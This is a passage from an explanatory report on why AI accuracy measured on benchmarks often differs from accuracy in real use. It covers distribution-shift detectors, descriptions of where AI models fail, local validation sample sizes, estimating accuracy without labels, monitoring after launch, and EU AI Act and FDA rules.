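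Park and colleagues set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of familiar inputs, then counted how many unfamiliar ones it caught. The skin model had confidently classified pictures of faces as types of lesion. The first two methods caught 100% and 95% of these pictures. The third, which uses the model's own outputs, caught none, so those outputs can be a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Park and colleagues note that this method improves if developers retrain the model for it.

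Faces are an easy test, however. On a different collection of skin lesion photographs, where the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, the three methods caught 10%, 26% and 14% of the images. On lung sounds from another stethoscope, where accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1%, the best method caught 46%. The detectors caught nearly everything in a closely related dataset only for Parkinson's disease, and the "patients" in that dataset were healthy people imitating the symptoms. Detectors work best on absurd inputs, which people can often recognise themselves, and less well on the subtle shifts that people are likely to miss.

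The researchers then turned the detector's result into a score from 0 to 100 and showed it to 192 people on Mechanical Turk. At least 95% of familiar inputs would score 90 or above. Participants read that each model was 90% accurate, then rated how much they trusted its results and whether they would base a medical decision on them. They did this for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without the score. They saw no real outcomes to learn from.

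High scores raised people's trust in results more than low scores reduced it (effect sizes of 0.48 and 0.32, where 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large). The effect on willingness to make a medical decision was smaller, at 0.20 and 0.16. After using the score, people could predict with moderate success which new inputs would score well, and they did best with photographs.

Park and colleagues point out that the choices were hypothetical and that they did not assign the scores at random. A low score always came with a strange input, such as a movement trace from someone jogging, so participants may have been reacting partly to the input. The study shows that people take notice of a shift score, but not that the score leads them to better decisions. Whether it does depends on how often the score is wrong.

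### What false alarms cost

We can use the detection rates above to calculate how much a user gains by following the flags. Suppose 1,000 cases reach a tool, 100 of them from a shifted source, and the detector mistakenly flags 5% of the 900 familiar cases. Suppose also that the user ignores the AI whenever she sees a flag and is right 75% of the time on her own. The table uses the accuracy and best detection rate for each of two of Park and colleagues' models, and assumes that flagged cases are as hard as the others from the same source.

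| | Skin photographs | Parkinson's movements |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy, familiar cases | 92% | 82% |
| AI's accuracy, shifted cases | 74% | 27% |
| Shifted cases flagged | 26 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Familiar cases flagged by mistake | 45 | 45 |
| All flagged cases | 71 | 144 |
| Right answers if she follows the AI on these | 61 | 63 |
| Right answers if she decides alone on these | 53 | 108 |

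With the skin model, the flags make her less accurate. Most of them are false alarms, and the AI is still right on about 85% of the flagged cases, so overruling it helps only if she does better than that on her own. The AI also makes about 98 errors in the 1,000 cases, and 88 of them aren't flagged. With the Parkinson's model, the same rule gives her 45 more right answers, because the detector is better and the AI does so badly on the shifted cases that almost any alternative is an improvement.

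When shifted inputs are rarer, a larger share of warnings are false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 skin photographs came from the shifted source, there would be about 50 false alarms for every two or three real ones. After that many false alarms, people may stop reading the warnings, as can happen with sepsis alerts in hospitals. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but catch even fewer of the shifted photographs.

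Rejecting the advice is therefore not always her best response to a flag. A flag on a skin photograph should lower her confidence from 92% to about 85%, which might be reason to ask a colleague but not to reverse the diagnosis. To know how far to lower her confidence, she needs the AI's accuracy on flagged cases, and measuring that requires correct answers for cases from the new source. A detector alone can show that a case is unusual, but not how much less accurate the AI is on it.

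### Describing where the AI fails

Developers who know how accurate the AI is on particular kinds of case can tell users. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such statements *behavior descriptions*. They recommend a few short descriptions that help users decide both whether to override the AI and what to choose instead.

The researchers tested the idea with 225 American online workers in nine groups. Each person labelled 30 items of one kind: hotel reviews (real or fake), satellite images (ten types of scene) or photographs of birds (ten species). Some had no AI, others had one with a stated accuracy of 90%, and others had the same AI with a description shown on the cases where it was weak. The researchers chose the AI's answers themselves, making it right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, 40% of five items from one weak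 group and 20% of five from another, or 73.3% overall. Participants apparently got no feedback. The weak groups came from the same collections as the other items, so the mix of cases changed without participants being told, but the source did not.

| Task | What happened with descriptions |
|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | About 14 points more accurate than people without AI, but less accurate than the AI alone |
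| Satellite images | No detectable change; people were about 90% accurate without help |
| Birds | About 8 points more accurate than people without AI, and better than the AI alone |

Those gains are relative to people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the three tasks between people who had the AI with descriptions and people who had it without them. The clearest evidence for the descriptions themselves comes from one of the weak bird groups, two species of woodpecker. People could tell the two apart without help, did significantly worse when they saw the AI's usually wrong answers, and recovered when they read in a description that the AI confused these species.

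With the hotel reviews, the descriptions led to no detectable improvement on the weak groups, although they gave people enough information to do better. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right on 20% of a group, anybody who always chose the opposite answer would be right on 80%. Doing this in both weak groups and following the AI elsewhere would have given 26 right answers out of 30, or 87%. People seem not to use advice this way, perhaps because they can't see for themselves why the opposite answer would be right, as they could with the woodpeckers by looking at the bird.

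Cabrera and colleagues also found that when descriptions marked the items the AI was weak on, people tended to rely on it more for ordinary items, which had no descriptions. This helped in their experiment because the AI was 95% accurate on ordinary items. After a distribution shift, though, an item may lack a description only because nobody has studied that kind of case yet, and people may take the absence to mean that the AI is reliable there. Shift detectors carry the same risk when they miss a case.

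Someone has to find the weak groups first. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They recorded people's answers with and without an AI, and compared both with the right answers. An algorithm then looked for clusters of similar cases in which people wrongly relied on the AI or wrongly ignored it. A language model described each cluster in words, such as highways at night, and refined its wording using cases that the description mistakenly included or left out.

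New participants then learned these rules in short lessons. They judged an example, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and read the rule for its whole cluster, along with how accurate people and the AI were on that cluster. The test cases came from the same collections as the cases used to make the rules. All participants, including those who had no lessons, first read a summary of the AI that gave its accuracy overall and on unusual subgroups. Some also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI beside each answer.

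One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred road photographs. The other was to answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
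| People with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points, the only significant improvement over people who had the AI alone. Participants who had taken the lessons used the button that accepts the AI's answer on 25.5% of photographs, compared with 16.5% for those who hadn't, so the gain didn't come from making people more wary. On the MMLU questions, the lessons had no effect. Mozannar and colleagues think this was because the AI was so much better than the people and its explanations were convincing. Accuracy on those questions was 5 points lower when people got recommendations without lessons, though that could be chance.

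The rules also depend on cases with known answers, because they describe where the AI failed on those cases. This study used thousands of labelled photographs and the judgments of 25 people. If a town replaces its traffic lights with a new design, or the cars get a different camera, the AI may fail on different cases, and the rules will then mislead people. A deployer would have to collect new labelled cases to find out whether this has happened, and could then use them to directly measure the AI's accuracy in use.

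Sometimes a model's failures are already on record, and describing them takes little work. Sivesind and Winje had published that their model caught only 53.2% of AI-written text from outside academia. Workado could have shown that figure beside the box where customers pasted their text.

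## What deployers can do with a benchmark figure

Regulators call a hospital, bank or school that uses an AI system a *deployer*. A deployer can replace the developer's stated accuracy with a figure for its own cases. The most reliable way is *local validation*, which means running the system on a sample of those cases, finding out the right answers and counting how often the system got them.

### How many cases to check

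The number depends on how precise the result has to be. If the deployer expects an accuracy of about *p* and wants a margin of error of *e* on either side, it needs roughly

*n* = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

cases with known right answers, where *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. This is the formula for a confidence interval, solved for the number of cases. For an accuracy around 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, it gives 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246. A margin of 10 points takes only 62 cases, and a margin of 2.5 points takes 984. The size of the organisation hardly matters, so a hospital that handles 100,000 cases a year needs about as many as one that handles 10,000.

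If a clinic checks only 50 cases and finds the tool right on 40, the usual formula gives an interval of 69% to 91%. That formula is unreliable for small samples because it calculates the margin as if the observed 80% were the true accuracy. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by including every accuracy *p* for which the observed 80% lies within 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/50) of *p*. Here it runs from 67% to 89%.

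If the seller promised 90% accuracy and the tool gets 40 of the clinic's 50 test cases right, the clinic has reason to doubt the promise, since a 90% accurate tool would get 40 or fewer right only about 2.5% of the time. But the clinic can't yet tell whether the tool is better than a doctor who is right on 75% of the same cases, because the tool's true accuracy could easily be 70% or 85%.

Checking a model on a rare condition takes a far larger sample. In the University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model, about 6.6% of hospital stays involved sepsis, so a random sample of 246 stays would include about 16 septic patients. The model caught 33% of septic patients in that test, and an estimate near 33% based on 16 patients has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. To cut the margin to 5 points, a hospital would need about 340 septic patients, or some 5,100 random stays. Reviewing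 only patients already known to have had sepsis would take less work, but it would show how many cases the model misses and not how many false alarms it raises.

### Which cases to check

The test sample has to come from the cases that people put to the system. For the family doctor who consulted the skin tool only when she was unsure, its accuracy was 74%. If her practice tested the tool on photographs of all its patients, the result would be about 91.5%, which would wrongly seem to confirm the seller's figure.

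A safer procedure is to log every use of the system and pick cases from the log at random. Picking cases whose outcomes are easiest to find could bias the result, because those may also be the easiest to judge. Whoever decides on the right answers should not see the system's answers first, since people tend to adopt advice they are shown.

A random sample can still include too few cases from a small group to show that the system does badly on it. If babies are 4% of a clinic's patients, 246 random cases include about ten. If the tool is right on six of those ten, that result is compatible with any accuracy from 31% to 83% for babies. The clinic can check more babies and then weight each group's accuracy by its share of patients. Suppose the tool is right on 180 of 200 adults and 60 of 100 babies. The raw total is 240 out of 300, or 80%, but the accuracy in use is 0.96 × 90% + 0.04 × 60% =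 88.8%. The clinic also learns that it shouldn't rely on the tool for babies.

Groh suggests that developers and subject experts work together to list the groups to look at, by asking who appears in the data, when and where the data come from, and who decided the right answers. Features that have mattered in past work include skin colour and surgical markings in medical images, and the number of people on screen in deepfake detection.

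Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial systems that classify gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong on less than 1% of men with light skin and on up to 35% of women with dark skin. The most common benchmarks consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so a good average score on them was weak evidence of accuracy on women with dark skin.

### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

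The expensive part of local validation is collecting correct answers. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to estimate accuracy without collecting new answers, using the model's confidence scores.

The obvious approach is to average the scores, so that a model with an average confidence of 90% counts as 90% accurate. But models are often overconfident on unfamiliar cases. *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) uses the scores differently:

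1. Run the model on held-out test cases with known answers and count its errors. Suppose the skin tool makes 85 errors on 1,000 photographs.
2. Find the confidence score that exactly 85 of those photographs fall below, say 0.70.
3. Run the model on cases from the new setting, for which nobody knows the right answers.
4. Take the share of new cases that score above 0.70 as the estimated accuracy. If 260 out of 1,000 score below it, the estimate is 74%.

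ATC assumes only that, in the new setting, the share of cases scoring below 0.70 still equals the share of errors. The 85 photographs with the lowest scores needn't be the ones the tool got wrong.

Garg and colleagues tested this on image and text collections for which they knew the right answers. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. For both methods, they first adjusted the confidence scores to fit the original test data.

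| New cases | Averaging the confidence scores | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Natural variations on ImageNet pictures | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC did better in every row, but its estimates were off by 11 to 18 points for the new subtypes in the last two rows. Deployers most need an estimate when their cases include types missing from the training data, but that is also when the estimates are least accurate.

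Every method of estimating a model's accuracy in a new setting relies on an assumption. Suppose half the people in a test set are ill, and a certain mark appears on 90% of the ill people and 30% of the healthy ones. A model that calls everyone with the mark ill, and everyone else healthy, is 80% accurate on this test set. At a new clinic, 36% of patients have the mark.

If this is a covariate shift, patients with and without the mark are as likely to be ill as they were in the test set, where 75% of people with the mark were ill and 87.5% of those without it were healthy. Since 36% of the clinic's patients have the mark, the model's accuracy there is 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%. If it is a label shift, the illness has become rarer, but 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy people still have the mark. Then 10% of the patients are ill, since 0.9 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 36%, and the accuracy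 is 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 70% = 72%.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so a method that gets one right must get the other wrong. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, nobody can work out the new accuracy from old labelled data and new unlabelled data without an assumption that fixes how inputs and right answers are related in the new setting. A few dozen diagnoses would help the clinic a great deal in choosing between the two explanations, because 35% of its patients are ill under the first and 10% under the second.

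In a simplified model that Garg and colleagues analyse, ATC estimates accuracy correctly when a shortcut stops predicting the answer, but overestimates it when the most clear-cut cases disappear. Like any check on inputs alone, it would also miss a pure concept shift. A low estimate is therefore a good reason to collect correct answers quickly, but a high estimate doesn't justify skipping that step. Some deployers can't use ATC because a finished product may not give them access to its confidence scores.

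### Testing for a harmful shift

Some changes in the inputs do no damage, so a deployer may first want to know whether a shift is harmful. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) developed a test for this, the Detectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. It checks whether the training data are enough to determine the correct answers for the new cases.

The researchers train additional models of the same type as the original on the same training data, but reward them for disagreeing with the original on a small set of new cases. With ten new cases, each disagreement counts 1/11 as much as agreement on one training case, so disagreeing on all ten counts less than agreeing on a single training case. The additional models therefore learn to disagree only where they can do so without losing agreement on the training data. Each one concentrates on the new cases where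 its predecessors still agreed with the original. The researchers then repeat the procedure with unseen cases from the original source. If the models disagree with the original much more often on the new cases than on those from the original source, the test signals a shift.

The network that told stars from moons by their location illustrates the idea. Another network could label every training picture correctly by shape. The two would always agree on pictures like those in training, but would disagree on every star in a corner associated with moons.

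Suppose the additional models find a different answer for 7 of 10 new cases but only 1 of 10 cases from the original source. If both sets came from the same source, a gap at least that large would appear about 1% of the time. Ginsberg and colleagues report that their test has its biggest advantage over earlier methods with very few new cases, as few as ten. An earlier method needed about 200 cases to detect artificial changes to images, such as cropping and rotation.

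A positive result doesn't show how far accuracy has fallen. It means other models could have learned different answers, but the original may still be right on all ten cases. A negative result doesn't rule out a drop, because the test would miss a concept shift. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that covariate shift is the only kind anyone can identify without the right answers. The test also requires the training data, so a hospital that bought its model would usually have to ask the seller to run it.

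### Monitoring after launch

A local validation applies only to the period when it was done. Groh recommends *dynamic benchmarking*, in which an organisation keeps drawing new batches of test cases under fixed rules instead of reusing one test set. For a deployer, this means continuing to check random samples after launch.

For each sampled case, the deployer should record the input, the system's answer, the user's final decision and the right answer. The user's decision shows whether people still follow good advice and whether they catch errors. The sample also has to include cases the system rejected or cleared. Otherwise the deployer has the same problem as the lender that saw outcomes only for the loans it approved. If outcomes take months to arrive, experts can review a sample sooner, though their judgments may be wrong too.

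There is no official standard for how large a drop should trigger action. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked the public this question in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) and proposed no threshold. A deployer whose local validation found 90% accuracy could check a random batch each month and raise an alarm if the number of errors reaches a limit. The deployer has to weigh false alarms against missed drops when setting that limit.

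| Cases checked each month | Errors that raise an alarm | Chance of an alarm at 90% accuracy | At 85% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 or more | 3% | 16% | 38% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 43% | 87% |
| 400 | 51 or more | 4% | 91% | over 99% |

These limits produce a false alarm roughly once every two to two and a half years. With 100 cases a month, the deployer would probably catch a drop to 80% in the first month. With 25 cases a month, catching that drop would take two or three months on average, and catching a drop to 85% would take about six.

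An alarm may be due to chance, so the sensible first response is to check another batch. When to stop using the system depends on how accurate people are without it. If the staff are right 75% of the time on their own, a fall from 90% to 85% is worth investigating, and a fall to 70% is a reason to switch the system off, at least for the cases responsible. It helps to set both levels before launch, because people may try to explain away poor results once the system is in use.

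Some signs that a system's accuracy may have changed appear before the correct answers are available to measure it. The FDA lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs, infrastructure, user behaviour and clinical guidelines among the factors that can affect a medical device. A new scanner or a revised guideline is therefore a reason to check an extra batch straight away.

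### Ways to report accuracy

The same test results can support very different statements to buyers.

| Format | Example | Use to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 91.5% accurate | comparing models on the same test |
| Range across sites | AUC of 0.54 to 0.72 at nine hospitals | seeing how much results vary between places |
| Accuracy by type of case | 95% on common conditions, 60% on unusual ones | calculating accuracy for the buyer's own mix |
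| Test population | 98.2% on research abstracts, half written by ChatGPT | judging whether the test cases resemble the buyer's |

A single figure is easy to apply to a task it doesn't describe, as when the CRiDiT chatbot used a general-knowledge score as its starting estimate for work in hiring, finance and law. A hospital given a range across sites still can't tell where in that range it will fall, and a breakdown by type doesn't cover types that nobody tested.

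Groh argues that stating a model's limitations clearly can reduce unexpected errors. Developers have standard documents for this, such as *model cards*, which briefly summarize what a model is for and how well it performs.

There is little evidence that people understand the fuller formats better, and most of it is indirect. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested descriptions of an AI's weak spots, which did not significantly raise overall accuracy. In the experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, people who chose between models paid more attention to the amount of training data than to its relevance, so they might well skip a statement of the test population. Neither experiment compared a single figure with a range or a breakdown, and a hospital's purchasing committee may read such documents more carefully than someone judging pictures online. The stronger argument for a breakdown by type is that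 buyers need it to work out the accuracy on their own mix of cases.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this information for *high-risk* systems. These include AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices (Annex I), and AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring (Annex III).

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to supply instructions that state the accuracy the provider found in testing and that deployers can expect. The instructions must also list "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact on" that accuracy. When appropriate, they must give the system's performance for specific groups of people and information about the training and test data. The Commission's *Article 15* also requires the provider to declare the accuracy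 metrics and the system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.

If an AI-text detector counted as high-risk, a provider that knew about the 74.5% result on non-academic text could hardly list only the 98.2% figure in its instructions. But the two articles set no minimum accuracy, and the words "when appropriate" give providers room to omit a breakdown by group.

Deployers will also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must monitor the system and, as far as they control the input data, make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must normally keep its automatic logs for at least six months, but a bank that learns only after a year whether its borrowers repay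 would have to keep them longer to measure accuracy in use. Article 26 doesn't require deployers to measure accuracy on their own cases before they start using the system.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already on the market before those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that buys a hiring tool in 2027 might therefore never receive the information required by Article 13.

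Providers will also need a plan for monitoring their systems after sale. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for this plan, but must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

### The FDA's position

The FDA acknowledges the gap between benchmark results and performance in use, but so far it has mostly asked questions about it. In its 2025 request for comment, the agency wrote that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly with past data or static benchmarks. It added that these methods can establish a baseline but "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which tools, data and staff hospitals and companies use to monitor devices, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. The request proposed no change in policy.

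The FDA's guidance is more detailed but not binding. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has appendices on validating performance and an example model card. The FDA put the final version on the B-list of its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2026.

Another guidance document covers updates to a device, such as retraining it after its patients have changed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the manufacturer of an approved device can agree on a plan for such changes in advance, so that it doesn't need a new submission for each one if the device remains safe and effective. The plan has to include performance requirements.

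In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on topics including monitoring after sale. It received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to the *GenAI* article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

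### The case against heavy local testing

If an expert needs ten minutes to decide the right answer for each case, 246 cases take 41 hours. Testing also delays the use of tools that may be good.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar argument about regulation in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It warns that rules that are too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It supports a framework that considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The letter is about the FDA's rules, not hospitals' own tests, but delay has a downside in both cases.

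A calculation shows when it is worth testing a tool before using it. Suppose a hospital's staff are right on 75% of 1,000 cases a month and would always follow the tool. If the tool is 90% accurate there, using it adds 150 right answers a month. If it is only 65% accurate, using it loses 100. If there is an 80% chance that it is 90% accurate, using it immediately gains an average of 0.8 × 150 − 0.2 × 100 = 100 right answers a month. Testing it for a month and then using it only if it is 90% accurate gains nothing in the first month and an average of 0.8 × 150 = 120 in each later one. On average, testing first therefore gives more right answers in total after the sixth month.

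Testing is better if the hospital would otherwise use the tool for more than six months without noticing a problem. If the chance of a bad tool is only 5%, that threshold rises to more than two years. The disagreement over local testing is therefore largely about how likely a serious drop is and how long it would go unnoticed. In the 2022 review of medical imaging, 24% of the algorithms lost at least 0.10 in AUC on outside data. People who don't learn the right answers may never notice such a drop, so testing will often be worth a month's delay.

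The delay can also be shorter than a month, because a deployer that only wants to rule out a very large drop in accuracy doesn't need 246 cases. In the example above, about 20 cases would be enough, on average, to be 95% sure that a tool with 65% accuracy doesn't have 90% accuracy. A hospital can also run the tool silently on current patients while staff work as before, as researchers in Massachusetts did with the sepsis model. No patient's care then depends on an untested tool, though someone still has to determine the right answers.

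Small sites have a harder time measuring accuracy because they see few cases. A rural clinic that checks 25 cases and finds the tool right on 17 knows only that the tool's accuracy there is probably between 48% and 83%. But it can combine its own result with results from elsewhere. Suppose the tool's accuracy at other clinics averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between clinics. With that spread, the outside results count as much as about 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² − 1 = 63 local cases. The combined estimate is (0.8 × 63 + 17) / (63 + 25), or about 77%, with a margin of about 9 points.

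If accuracy varied more from clinic to clinic, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the outside results would count as only 15 cases and the estimate would fall to about 73%. The calculation also assumes that the clinic is broadly similar to the others. The clinic needs results from many sites to do the calculation, and usually only the seller is in contact with all of them.
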